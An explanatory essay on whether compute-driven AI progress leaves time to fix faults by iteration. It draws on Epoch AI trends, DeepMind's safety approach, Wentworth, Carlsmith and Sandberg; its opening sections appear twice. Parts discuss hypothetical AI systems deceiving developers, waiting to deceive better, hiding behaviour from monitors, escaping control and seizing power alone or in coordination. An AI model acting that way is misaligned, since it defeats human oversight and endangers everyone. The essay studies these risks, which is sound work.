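# Would hardware-driven AI progress leave time to correct AI systems by trial and error?

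## What hardware-driven growth and iterative correction mean

Hardware-driven growth is growth in the abilities of AI systems that comes mainly from more computing power, with better algorithms and data playing a small part. It interests AI safety researchers because it could affect whether developers have time to correct faults. Developers discover many faults only after building a system and watching it work. If each new system is only a little stronger than the last, they may be able to find a fault, fix it and apply the lesson to the next system well before any system is strong enough for a fault to do irreversible damage. Engineers made boilers, bridges and aircraft safer by this kind of trial and error, or iterative correction. Whether it would work for AI depends partly on how fast the systems improve, which depends on what drives the improvement.

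### Training compute

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a network by repeatedly running it on enormous amounts of text or other data, measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers slightly. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

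The total number of operations is the number of chips, times each chip's top speed in operations per second, times the length of the run in seconds, times the share of top speed that the chips reach in practice. Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

A developer can raise the total in three ways. Better chips give more computing power for each dollar, which is to say that their *price-performance* improves. More money buys more chips. And a longer training run gets more operations out of the chips the developer already has. All three have been at work in leading models since 2018: Epoch AI puts the yearly growth at about 1.4 times for the speed of the chips, 1.7 times for their number and 1.5 times for the length of the runs. (The figure for speed is not quite price-performance,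 since a faster chip may also cost more.)

These routes differ in how suddenly they can change and how long they can continue. Chips improve through years of design and factory work, while budgets can change much faster. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. That spending covers running models as well as training them, but no chip improved ninetyfold in three years, so nearly all of the increase in what Anthropic could compute came from its budget. Lengthening training runs helps only up to a point, because a shorter run that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts that point at about nine months and expects leading developers to reach it around 2027.

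### Software progress and effective compute

Developers can also get more out of each operation through *software progress*, which means better algorithms and data. Researchers measure it by how much less training compute a developer needs to reach the same capability, as Epoch AI explains in a newsletter essay.

A public programming contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, shows this on a small scale. Contestants race to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its prediction error on a set of web text falls below a fixed level. The chips and the target stay the same, so every speedup has to come from the program. Contestants started from a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2024, which took 45 minutes. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* lists the records that followed.

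## What hardware-driven growth and iterative correction mean

Hardware-driven growth is improvement in AI systems' abilities that comes mainly from more computing power, with better algorithms and data playing a small part. It interests AI safety researchers because it may affect whether developers have time to correct faults, many of which they discover only after building a system and watching it work. If each new system is only a little stronger than the last, developers may be able to find a fault, repair it and apply the lesson to the next system well before any system is strong enough for a fault to do irreversible damage. Engineers made boilers, bridges and aircraft safer by this kind of trial and error, or iterative correction. Whether it would work for AI depends partly on how fast the systems improve, which depends on what drives the improvement.

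### Training compute

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a network by running it on enormous amounts of text or other data, repeatedly measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce them. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

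The total number of operations is the number of chips, times each chip's top speed in operations per second, times the length of the run in seconds, times the share of that top speed the chips reach in practice. Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

A developer can raise the total in three ways. Better chips give more computing power for each dollar, which is to say that their *price-performance* improves. More money buys more chips. And a longer training run gets more operations out of the chips the developer already has. All three have been at work in leading models since 2018: Epoch AI puts the yearly growth at about 1.4 times for the speed of the chips, 1.7 times for their number and 1.5 times for the length of the runs. (The figure for speed is not quite price-performance,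 since a faster chip may also cost more.)

These routes differ in how suddenly they can change and how long they can go on. Chips improve through years of design and factory work, while budgets can change much faster. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. That money pays for running models as well as training them, but spending rose about ninetyfold and no chip's value for money improved that much in three years, so most of the increase in Anthropic's computing power must have come from its budget. Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, and eventually a shorter run that starts later gives a better result. Epoch AI puts that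 point at about nine months and expects leading developers to reach it around 2027.

### Software progress and effective compute

Developers can also get more out of each operation through *software progress*, which means better algorithms and better data. Researchers measure it by how much less training compute a developer needs to reach the same capability, as Epoch AI explains in a newsletter essay.

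The NanoGPT speedrun, a public programming contest, shows this on a small scale. Contestants compete to train a small language model in the least time on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, until its prediction error on a set of web text falls below a fixed level. The chips and the target stay the same, so every gain must come from the program. Contestants started from a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes in early 2024. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the records that followed. Better settings for the size of each adjustment to the model, together with a new way of encoding the position of words, cut the time to 31.4 minutes. Muon, a new rule for turning measured errors into adjustments, cut it to 24.9. Later changes to the network's internal design cut it from 22.3 minutes to 15.2. By January 2025 the record was about 3 minutes, according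 to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. In *Aster* (2026), an AI research system of the same name cut it to 95.2 seconds, about a twenty-eighth of the original time.

Part of that gain falls outside the definition, because the contest measures elapsed time and some entrants won by keeping the chips busier without much changing the number of operations. One record came from upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch, the programming library the code runs on. The last 1.6 seconds saved came from low-level code that moved data through the chips more efficiently and skipped some needless recalculation. So training compute fell by less than a factor of 28. Gains on a small model also don't always carry over to a large one, although Muon's did well enough for the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, to adopt it.

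To put hardware and software on one scale, researchers use *effective compute*:

effective compute = software efficiency × training compute

Suppose a developer trained last year's model with 10²⁵ operations. This year the developer uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and better software has cut the compute needed for any given ability to a third, so software efficiency has risen from 1 to 3. Effective compute is now 3 × 4 × 10²⁵, or 1.2 × 10²⁶. The developer would have needed that many operations to get a model this good with last year's software. Effective compute has grown twelvefold, with a factor of four from hardware and a factor of three from software.

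This simple sum holds only if a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Some improvements save a larger proportion in large runs, so a developer who only buys more chips will also seem to have better software, and the two factors become hard to tell apart.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a common measure of what AI models can do. Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Equal steps on the scale are meant to represent equal gains in capability. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation uses only benchmark results as data, so researchers can compare the index with training compute, which is not an input.

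### Two senses of "hardware-driven"

In the strict sense, growth is hardware-driven only when it comes from better chips while budgets, the length of training runs and software stay the same. In the loose sense, any growth in training compute counts, whether from better chips, bigger budgets or longer runs.

People who argue about AI timelines easily slip from one sense to the other. This matters because describing hardware as slow and predictable suits chip engineering, where each generation takes years and needs new equipment. The description fits budgets badly, as Anthropic's budget shows. A budget can also stop growing from one year to the next if investors lose patience, so growth in the loose sense can slow abruptly as well as speed up.

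### Four trajectories

The pace of progress matters most during *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from doing some human cognitive work to doing all of it and more. The table compares four trajectories, using round numbers for the growth rates as illustration.

| Trajectory | What grows | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Better chips only | Price-performance, 1.4× a year | 1.4× | about 20 years |
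| (b) Growing compute, little software progress | Training compute from all causes, 4× a year | 4× | about 5 years |
| (c) Compute and software together | Training compute, 4× a year; software efficiency, 3× a year | 12× | just under 3 years |
| (d) Self-accelerating software | Software efficiency, at a rate that itself keeps rising | Higher each year | No fixed figure |

Hardware-driven growth strictly means AI progress that comes only from better chips, and loosely means progress that comes from growing compute, with little improvement in software. Neither sense describes recent years, when compute and software have both grown several-fold each year, though estimates for software are very uncertain.

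In trajectory (d), AI systems take over improving AI software. Better systems do more or better research, which produces still better systems, without extra chips or human researchers. Much of the worry about this trajectory comes from how short this loop is. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that a software improvement takes effect as soon as someone has trained a new model, while an increase in chip production has to wait for new factories. AI systems could also speed up chip design, so even growth in trajectory (a) might not stay at 1.4 times a year.

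An unforeseen breakthrough could interrupt any of the four trajectories. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, was one such breakthrough. It replaced an older design and made much better use of large amounts of compute. According to the newsletter essay from Epoch AI, discoveries big enough to raise capability sharply on the same compute are possible but probably hard to make, since researchers would otherwise have made them already. A discovery that raised software efficiency thirtyfold would be equal to about ten years of growth under (a) and about sixteen months under (c). A single discovery could therefore eliminate more of the extra time on a slower trajectory, especially if developers had meanwhile built up a stock of chips that existing software could not fully exploit (a *hardware overhang*).

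### A correction round

A *correction round* is one pass of building a system, finding a fault, changing the system and checking that the change worked. For example, a company that makes washing machines goes through correction rounds as it fixes faults in its machines.

1. Build. The company produces a new model and sells the first few thousand.
2. Observe. Some owners complain that the machine creeps across the floor during the spin cycle.
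3. Diagnose. Engineers load one of the machines with a single wet bath mat and film the drum. At a certain speed the lopsided load makes the drum swing in time with its springs, so that every turn adds to the swing.
4. Change. They fit stronger dampers and alter the control program so that the drum shuffles the laundry about before it speeds up.
5. Verify. They run the machine with the bath mat again, and then with a full drum and an empty one, to check that the shaking has stopped and that the new parts have caused no new trouble.

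Any of these steps can go wrong. If nobody washes a bath mat on its own in the first year, the fault goes unnoticed. Engineers who treat only the symptom might fit rubber feet, which keep the machine in place while the drum continues to damage its bearings. If they test only with the bath mat, they may miss that the new dampers fail under a full load. The company survives most such mistakes because a bad washing machine does not prevent it from building a better one.

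AI developers already work this way. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. When someone finds one, the developers can fix the flaw in the next version. CeSIA warns that in a fast takeoff, a system could become too powerful to modify safely before the fix was ready. The fault that worries safety researchers most is *misalignment*, a system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Unlike a faulty washing machine, a capable misaligned system could have reasons to hide the fault or resist the repair.

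The length of a round matters as much as the length of takeoff. If a round takes six months and developers keep scaling up in the meantime, the repaired system may be much larger than the faulty one. When effective compute grows 1.4 times a year, it increases by about a fifth during the round, so the two systems are similar. When it grows 12 times a year, it reaches about three and a half times its starting level, and the repair has to work in a far more

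 advanced system than the one in which developers found the fault. Developers could stop scaling until they finished the repair, but they would risk falling behind a competitor who kept going. Better tools, including ones that AI provides, could also shorten the round.

### Three separate questions

Whether hardware-driven progress would leave time for trial and error depends on three questions, and answering yes to one does not answer the others.

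Whether such growth would be slow enough depends on how many rounds of correction developers can complete before a fault could become irreversible. The answer may differ a great deal between the strict and the loose sense.

Trial and error works only if each round teaches developers what they need to know. Even twenty years of rounds would be of little use if the dangerous faults appeared only in systems already too powerful to correct, or if developers kept treating the symptoms of faults without fixing their causes.

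Better chips alone might leave decades to correct AI systems by trial and error, but that offers little reassurance if developers also keep raising their budgets and improving their software.

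## The argument that gradual growth allows repeated correction

The case for trial and error requires that capability rise gradually when the resources behind it do, that developers get enough rounds of correction before their systems become dangerous, and that they learn something from each round that still applies to the next, stronger system. Slower hardware-driven growth most directly affects the number of rounds.

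### Counting the rounds

The number of rounds available is a simple division:

number of rounds = capability span ÷ (growth per year × length of a round in years)

The span runs from the weakest system in which developers could find a given fault to the first system in which that fault could do irreversible damage. Suppose it is 20 points on some scale of capability, and a round takes three months. If capability grows by 5 points a year, it rises 1.25 points during each round, and developers have time for 16 rounds. If it grows by 20 points a year, it rises 5 points during each round, and they have time for 4. (These figures are invented. Nobody knows how long the span is or where on any existing scale it would end.)

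If each round took a year instead of three months, developers on the slow path would also get only 4 rounds, so faster testing and repair could help as much as slower growth.

The span also differs between faults. A fault that first appears 5 points before the danger level leaves time for 4 three-month rounds on the slow path and 1 on the fast path. If a fault first appears in a system that can already do irreversible damage, the span is zero, which leaves no time for any rounds at any rate of growth.

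Accelerating growth leaves developers fewer rounds of correction when they need them most. If growth starts at 5 points a year and doubles every year, capability covers the 20 points in two and a quarter years, which is enough time for 9 rounds. But only one of those rounds falls within the last 5 points, compared with 4 if growth had stayed at 5 points a year.

To compare the trajectories from the previous section, suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points. Better chips alone, at 1.4 times a year, then add about 1.5 points a year and leave time for about 55 three-month rounds. Compute growth from all causes, at 4 times a year, adds 6 points a year and leaves time for 13 rounds. Compute and software together, at 12 times a year, add nearly 11 points a year and leave time for 7. The 10-point figure is invented too, but the ratios would be the same with any other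 figure, as long as each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Hardware-driven growth in the strict sense allows about seven times as many rounds as compute and software growing together, and in the loose sense less than twice as many.

### Whether capability follows its inputs

The calculations above assume that capability rises steadily with resources. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, calls a version of this assumption *approximate continuity*. In this version, general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, without large sudden jumps as long as those inputs grow gradually. Some surprises are tolerable, but they should be rare enough to deal with at reasonable expense, each should affect only a narrow ability, and a model shouldn't go from completely incapable of a task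 to reliably capable of it in one step. A model with one sudden new skill would probably still lack others it needed to carry out a complex and harmful plan.

Shah and colleagues argue partly from how technology develops in general. When thousands of people work on a problem, they split it into smaller ones, and after a sudden success on one, overall progress is usually still limited by the others. Grace and colleagues (2021), whom they cite, searched history for exceptions and found several jumps equal to more than a century of earlier progress. But they had to search widely to find these, which Grace took as a sign that such a jump in AI was fairly unlikely.

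The rest of the case comes from language models. Owen (2024) found that average scores on large sets of test questions were predictable to within 20 percentage points for a model with ten times the training compute. Ruan and colleagues (2024) summarized eight benchmarks with a few underlying factors, and the main one rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of compute. Twenty points is a wide margin for anyone planning safeguards, but neither result suggests a sudden jump in capabilities.

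Performance on single tasks is more erratic. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which models went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. GPT-3 did so on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect, and each step was a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training compute. Such jumps are less worrying if compute grows slowly. With better chips alone, a tenfold increase takes almost seven years, and developers would presumably train several models in that time and might notice the ability emerging in any of them. If compute quadruples every year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months.

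Some jumps also result from how a task is scored. Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer and earns a mark only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time will score 11%. At 95% per digit it will score 60%, and at 99% it will score 90%, so gradual gains in skill produce large jumps in the score. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) found that most reported jumps in one large collection of tasks involved abrupt scoring like this. But as Shah and colleagues concede, the abrupt measure is often the one people care about. A cyberattack with one wrong step may fail completely, so the ability to do harm could appear suddenly even if every underlying skill improves gradually.

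They also worry about new ways of using existing models. If someone outside the developer discovered a technique that greatly improved a released model, users everywhere would gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety. Such a discovery needs no new chips, so slow hardware progress wouldn't delay it.

Approximate continuity doesn't limit how fast the inputs grow, and Shah and colleagues explicitly assume no limit on the rate of progress in calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, research effort could multiply within months. Capability might rise smoothly with it and still leave developers very little time to react. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Filan asked Albanie, one of Shah's co-authors, how people could keep up if they had to devise new safeguards every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie replied that developers would have to reassess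 the risk at shorter and shorter intervals, rely heavily on AI systems to do the safety research, and stop if they couldn't become confident enough about the next step.

Slow hardware would fill this gap. If growth came only from better chips, the main input would move at the pace of chip engineering, and progress that was smooth relative to inputs would be smooth in time as well. The loose sense offers less assurance, because a developer can multiply its budget between one model and the next. A model with 100 times the training compute of its predecessor might be far more capable without any breach of approximate continuity, since the input itself had jumped. (Better software that put a hardware overhang to use could have a similar effect.)

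### Capital costs and sudden leads

Smooth progress on average would help little if one new system could suddenly outmatch everything else in the world. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who used to work on AI safety at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, thinks this won't happen. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he cites the capital a new model requires, the fairly slow improvement during training, and how smooth progress has been so far. He concludes that with alignment, the task of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend, "we can fail at it many times and still be OK".

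The argument from capital is that a much stronger model needs a much larger set of chips, and raising the money and installing the chips takes time, during which competitors can do the same. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) reported in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that even companies with budgets of several billion dollars were waiting months or years for large chip orders. So the strongest new model should arrive in a world that already contains others nearly as strong, along with whatever defences people have built with them.

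This is a good argument if hardware is what limits progress. If it isn't, a developer with a much better algorithm could pull ahead on chips it already owned, and its competitors would see no unusual spending to warn them. High costs also reduce the number of competitors, so a very rich developer that took the lead might keep it for longer.

The cost of training delays the arrival of a new model, but does little to limit how quickly a developer can then run many copies on the chips that trained it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips, while training takes tens of thousands. At 40 chips a copy, a developer with 20,000 chips could run 500 copies on the day training ended, without further investment.

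Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, draws a practical lesson from gradual progress: "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models," he told Transformer. Under this approach, each safeguard has to work only until developers revise it for the next system. The slower compute grows, the less each safeguard has to withstand before that revision.

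### What overseers can see

Growth that depends on hardware is also easier for outsiders to watch. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are physical objects that people can count, and that each type has a known speed. In 2024, a leading AI supercomputer contained tens of thousands of chips, used as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes, and stood in an industrial building that needed permits and a large power connection. A few companies dominate advanced chip production, so regulators could track the chips from the factory. An overseer who knows how many chips a company or country has, and how fast they are, can estimate the largest training run it could carry out, then use past trends to make a first guess at what the resulting model will be able to do.

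Algorithms can't be counted the way chips can. A researcher can copy one in seconds, and a company can keep one secret until it releases a product. An overseer who tracked only chips would therefore see hardware-driven growth coming, perhaps a year or more ahead, while a data centre was being built, but could miss software-driven growth entirely.

Sastry and colleagues give the main reply themselves. Every year developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of performance, and each operation costs less. If developers also learn to spread one training run over many small data centres, they will no longer need large sites that are easy to detect. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous level of capability costs $1 billion today. If software efficiency triples and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 each year, the same training will cost about $13.5 million in three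 years, and far more organisations will be able to afford it without attracting notice. If only price-performance improves, it will still cost about $364 million. Oversight through chips would therefore work best if progress came only from hardware, because the number of operations needed would not keep falling.

The weakening matters less for the leading models. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the compute needed at the frontier will rise even while the compute needed for any fixed level of capability falls. Overseers can then still watch the few developers at the frontier. That helps if one of them builds the first dangerous system, but it doesn't stop others from reaching the same level some years later with much less equipment.

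Seeing a data centre also reveals little about the faults of a model being trained there. Many data centres do several kinds of work, so an overseer would know that a training run was under way only if the owner reported how customers used the chips. Even then, the overseer would know only that a stronger model was coming. That could persuade a government to insist on more testing, but developers would still have to find out what was wrong with the model.

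### How correction can fail even with time to spare

Sixteen rounds of correction would help little if the corrections failed. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that if trial and error works for AI safety, people will probably survive anyway, so researchers who want to reduce the danger should concentrate on the ways it could fail. One can accept this advice about where to direct effort without thinking that failure is likely.

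Wentworth begins with two well-known ways that trial and error could fail. The first is a fast takeoff, which would leave no time for a second attempt. Slower growth prevents this almost by definition. The second is that a system might behave well to deceive its developers, who would then learn nothing from watching it. Slower growth may help here too. If the ability to deceive develops gradually, some systems may try it while they are still bad at it, and developers will have a chance to catch them. But a system that understood its limits might wait until it was better at deceiving them.

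Wentworth's other examples don't depend on speed or cunning. In one, a software executive pays programmers more when fewer error messages appear on a dashboard. The programmers then write software that fails without showing a message, and the customers are no better off. He thinks a widely used training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, has the same defect. People rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to earn higher ratings. This removes faults that the raters notice and favours any that they regularly overlook.

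If a model has 100 faults and raters can recognise only 60 of them, enough training might remove all 60. The developers would then know of no faults, although 40 remained. Training for 16 rounds instead of 4 would reveal none of the 40, and could make matters worse, since every round selects again for behaviour that satisfies the raters. Extra time helps only if developers use it for separate checks and keep the results out of training. Shah and colleagues make much the same recommendation about monitoring, because a system trained against its monitor could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

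Wentworth anticipates the objection that companies routinely reward people for hiding problems and the world has survived. He replies that it survived only because twentieth-century technology made it hard to wipe out humanity. If he is right, a good record with weak systems is poor evidence that hidden faults will stay harmless in strong ones.

A round can also fail because nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines someone asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works as promised, and people build it all over the world, but the person never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. Testing doesn't reveal the danger because nothing goes wrong during the tests. Slower growth helps somewhat here, because millions of people would use each system for longer before a stronger one replaced it, and Shah and colleagues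 expect users collectively to discover abilities that a developer has missed. More users with more time are more likely to discover the missing question, although they may discover it through an accident.

Asking an AI system what to worry about may not solve this. In another of Wentworth's examples, a medieval lord watches an enemy mix the ingredients of gunpowder. One AI adviser tells him the powder will explode, and another says the mixing is a ceremony that lets the enemy see from afar. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them. He could follow the recipe himself, but then he would be mixing explosives on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust. More time would help him if he used it to learn chemistry, but he would still fall further behind with each round if his advisers' knowledge grew faster than his own.

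Leaded petrol is an example of slow feedback. It made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have revealed no problem. The harm to people's minds and behaviour appeared only after decades of large-scale use. Slower growth helps most directly with this kind of failure, because developers lack only time, but the growth has to be very slow. If a fault takes ten years to show, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points, as before, better chips alone would take almost 14 years to cover the 20-point span, which is enough for one round of correction. If compute quadrupled every year, it would cover the span in just over three years, long before anyone noticed the fault.

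Slower growth helps least with goals that nobody can measure. Wentworth borrows an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which works. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice can't judge success by his vote, because persuading him and informing him can produce the same one. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging reports. More trial and error would make a system better at whatever its developers measured, including through methods they would reject if they understood them. Christiano expects people to keep up for a while by improving their measures, until the systems become too complicated for them to judge. Slower growth would lengthen that period and might give people time to develop better measures, but more trials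 alone wouldn't produce them.

### The first critical try

Even rounds of correction that worked well would stop at some point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that developers must get alignment right on the *first critical try*, the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. He accepts that they can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but once they run a dangerous one, a bad enough error would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas were sound.

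Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, quotes this passage and argues that the worry about having only one try depends on two further claims: that failure is reasonably likely, and that developers can't learn enough about dangerous systems from systems too weak to be dangerous. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since someone who was poisoned would learn nothing useful from the mistake, but it isn't alarming because the chance of poison is tiny. People also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time, as with the moon landing, because they have practised under similar conditions with less at stake. The second claim could be true if, for example, AI systems actively worked against attempts to find out what they wanted.

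Carlsmith then ties the timing of a critical try to a *decisive strategic advantage*, which AI systems have if they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four kinds of this advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | Carlsmith's view of preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without the cooperation of any other | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with each system |
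| Coordination | A group of agents could take over by working together, and they are able to do so | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to hold others in check |
| Short-term correlation | Agents could disempower nearly everyone by each seeking power within a short period, without working together | Harder still, because cutting off communication between the agents isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same could happen over a long period | Easier than over a short period, because people have longer to notice and correct each case |

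Slower growth helps most against a unilateral advantage. If each new system is only slightly stronger than those already in use, the rest of the world has a good chance of containing it. Garriga-Alonso's argument from capital addresses only this kind of advantage.

The other kinds can arise without a sudden lead. People might come to rely on AI for cybersecurity, for supervising other AI and for armed forces, one reasonable step at a time, until the systems together held more power than anyone who might oppose them. No single system would need to be far ahead of the others. Slower growth gives people longer to notice this and to build defences that don't depend on AI agents, but it doesn't give them a reason to use that time if each step is profitable.

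Events outside AI could then trigger a short-term correlation, in which many systems try to seize power at about the same time. Carlsmith mentions war and natural disaster, either of which might make such attempts worthwhile. One system's attempt could also encourage others to join in. People may be able to deal with one system's escape from human control before a second escapes six months later, but if the second escapes within days, they may have no time to recover, even after years of gradual progress.

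A critical try may not have a clear date either. Carlsmith notes that an attempt to take over would succeed with some probability, so there might be a succession of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last. Gradual growth spreads that succession over more time. An early attempt could then fail and serve as a warning, as long as some system tried when its chances were poor. If systems waited for better chances, developers would get no such warning and could go through the whole succession without knowing that they had passed the point where a mistake would be final.

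### Learning from systems that are not yet dangerous

Much of the disagreement therefore concerns how much developers can learn before that point. Carlsmith stresses that they can learn from failures short of catastrophe. For instance, they might catch an AI system trying to take over and study what led to it. Researchers can also deliberately create misaligned systems in small, controlled settings and use them to test methods of detecting and correcting misalignment. Gradual growth allows more of both kinds of learning, with systems that increasingly resemble the dangerous ones.

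Several researchers who are fairly optimistic about repeated correction still expect trouble when systems surpass people. Leike, who had praised gradual improvement, told Transformer that alignment research was still "on easy mode" because current models weren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects many methods to start failing on models far beyond human ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that when systems become more powerful than humans, they will be able to do far more, including hide their actions. If so, developers could reach that level in small, predictable steps and still find that lessons from weaker systems no longer applied.

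*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) answers Wentworth more directly. It describes an imaginary system called Yunna, whose many copies work together like a thousand very clever and fast-thinking people. Yunna's training has made her roughly *corrigible*, meaning that she accepts correction and shutdown, though her developers' examples contained mistakes. The developers can read her reasoning, study the network's internal workings and set traps for misbehaviour. The question is whether they could gradually make her fully corrigible. According to the essay, trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail, but there is no proof that it must.

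The essay groups Wentworth's failures into three and estimates the chance that each brings disaster: 25% for sudden jumps in capability, 50% for deception, and 70% for confusion about what to aim for or measure. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. The author calls this thinking out loud, so these are only rough guesses. On these numbers, if gradual hardware growth ruled out sudden jumps and changed nothing else, the chance of success would rise only to 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. Most of the benefit would have to come from using the extra time to reduce deception and confusion.

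One objection in the comments is that training can reward Yunna only for what people observe, so it can reward her for appearing to search her own mind for bad intentions, whether or not she does. The author compares her with a pupil learning algebra. A pupil who passes one test may have memorised a trick, but most people would accept that the pupil knows algebra after passing many varied tests with the teacher out of the room and no device to cheat with. Motives are harder to test than abilities, especially when someone knows they are being watched. The author answers that developers could test copies of Yunna that believed nobody was watching, and that even imperfect tests would provide evidence.

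The critic replies that people who rely on indirect measures often misunderstand how the measure relates to what they care about, and may draw the opposite of the right conclusion. Other fields avoid this partly because customers can recognise a bad product. This is a serious problem for repeated correction, because developers who rely on a misleading test could make many rounds of corrections in the wrong direction. The objection is less convincing as proof that no test can help, since developers can compare several kinds of evidence, including crude checks of a network's internal workings, and gradual growth gives them more chances to find out which kinds are misleading.

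Every technical plan for superhuman AI has to extrapolate from the available evidence to a system that doesn't exist yet. Researchers who test repairs on present models have to assume that the repairs will work on much stronger ones. Those who prefer mathematical theories of intelligent agents can't check their theories against superhuman AI in advance either. A plan can't be faulted just for extrapolating, since its rivals do too, but plans can differ greatly in how far they extrapolate.

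Developers have some control over this distance. They could train models in smaller steps, or test a system with new superhuman abilities where it could do only limited damage, and change their plans before going further. Their decisions therefore partly determine whether they are in what Wentworth calls a world where iteration works or one where it fails. Slower growth also shortens the distance, but only if developers complete a round of correction before moving on.

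## Takeoff models that separate hardware from software

How much time developers have to correct AI systems may depend on whether the chips or the software arrives last. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) built an argument on this difference in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (a *singularity* here is runaway growth of machine intelligence). They started from a forecast by several AI researchers that cheap chips would exceed the processing power of a human brain within a few decades, that researchers would write the software within another twenty years, and that human-level AI would therefore exist before 2060. In a summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg noted that critics usually attack the step from chips to software, since someone can own a powerful computer without knowing how to program a mind.

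### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

If researchers already know how to write the software, someone will build the first human-level system as soon as a very rich project can afford the chips. That project will have little computing power left over, so further copies will have to wait for more chips. If researchers don't yet know how to write the software, chips will keep getting cheaper while they work it out, and there will be enough computing power to run many copies by the time the first system is built.

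Suppose that running one copy of a human-level program takes a billion dollars' worth of chips in 2030, and that no project ever spends more than that. If researchers have the program in 2030, they can run one copy at first. With price-performance improving by a factor of 1.4 each year, the same budget buys enough chips for two copies after about two years, ten after nearly seven and a hundred after nearly fourteen. If researchers don't finish the program until 2050, chips will have improved about 840-fold, and about 840 copies can run as soon as the program is finished. The capacity that built up unused between 2030 and 2050 is called a hardware overhang.

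An overhang builds up much faster if budgets grow too. If the largest project's computing power quadruples every year, a five-year delay in the software is enough for 1,024 copies. Developers could also use the spare chips to run the software faster. Salamon (2011) pointed out that software can think faster when moved to faster hardware, so a program that arrives late might run at far more than human speed from the start.

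Developers would have more time to correct faults if the program were ready in 2030, because they could study a single expensive copy for two years before they could afford a second. If the program were not ready until 2050, hundreds of copies could be at work before developers had finished their first round of correction.

Sandberg thought there were signs that software limited AI progress more than hardware did. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Some inventions have to be made in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten. He concluded that if the software arrives soon, takeoff should at first go only as fast as chips improve, but if it arrives late, takeoff should be sharp and come with little warning.

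Hardware and software are harder to separate in practice. As *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) points out, better software can let a program use more chips at once, and faster chips let researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better software. A model of AI progress therefore has to include hardware, software, and their effects on each other.

### How Davidson's model works

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents such a model, built at Open Philanthropy, a research and grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI coded the model and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, announced a version anyone can run with their own numbers.

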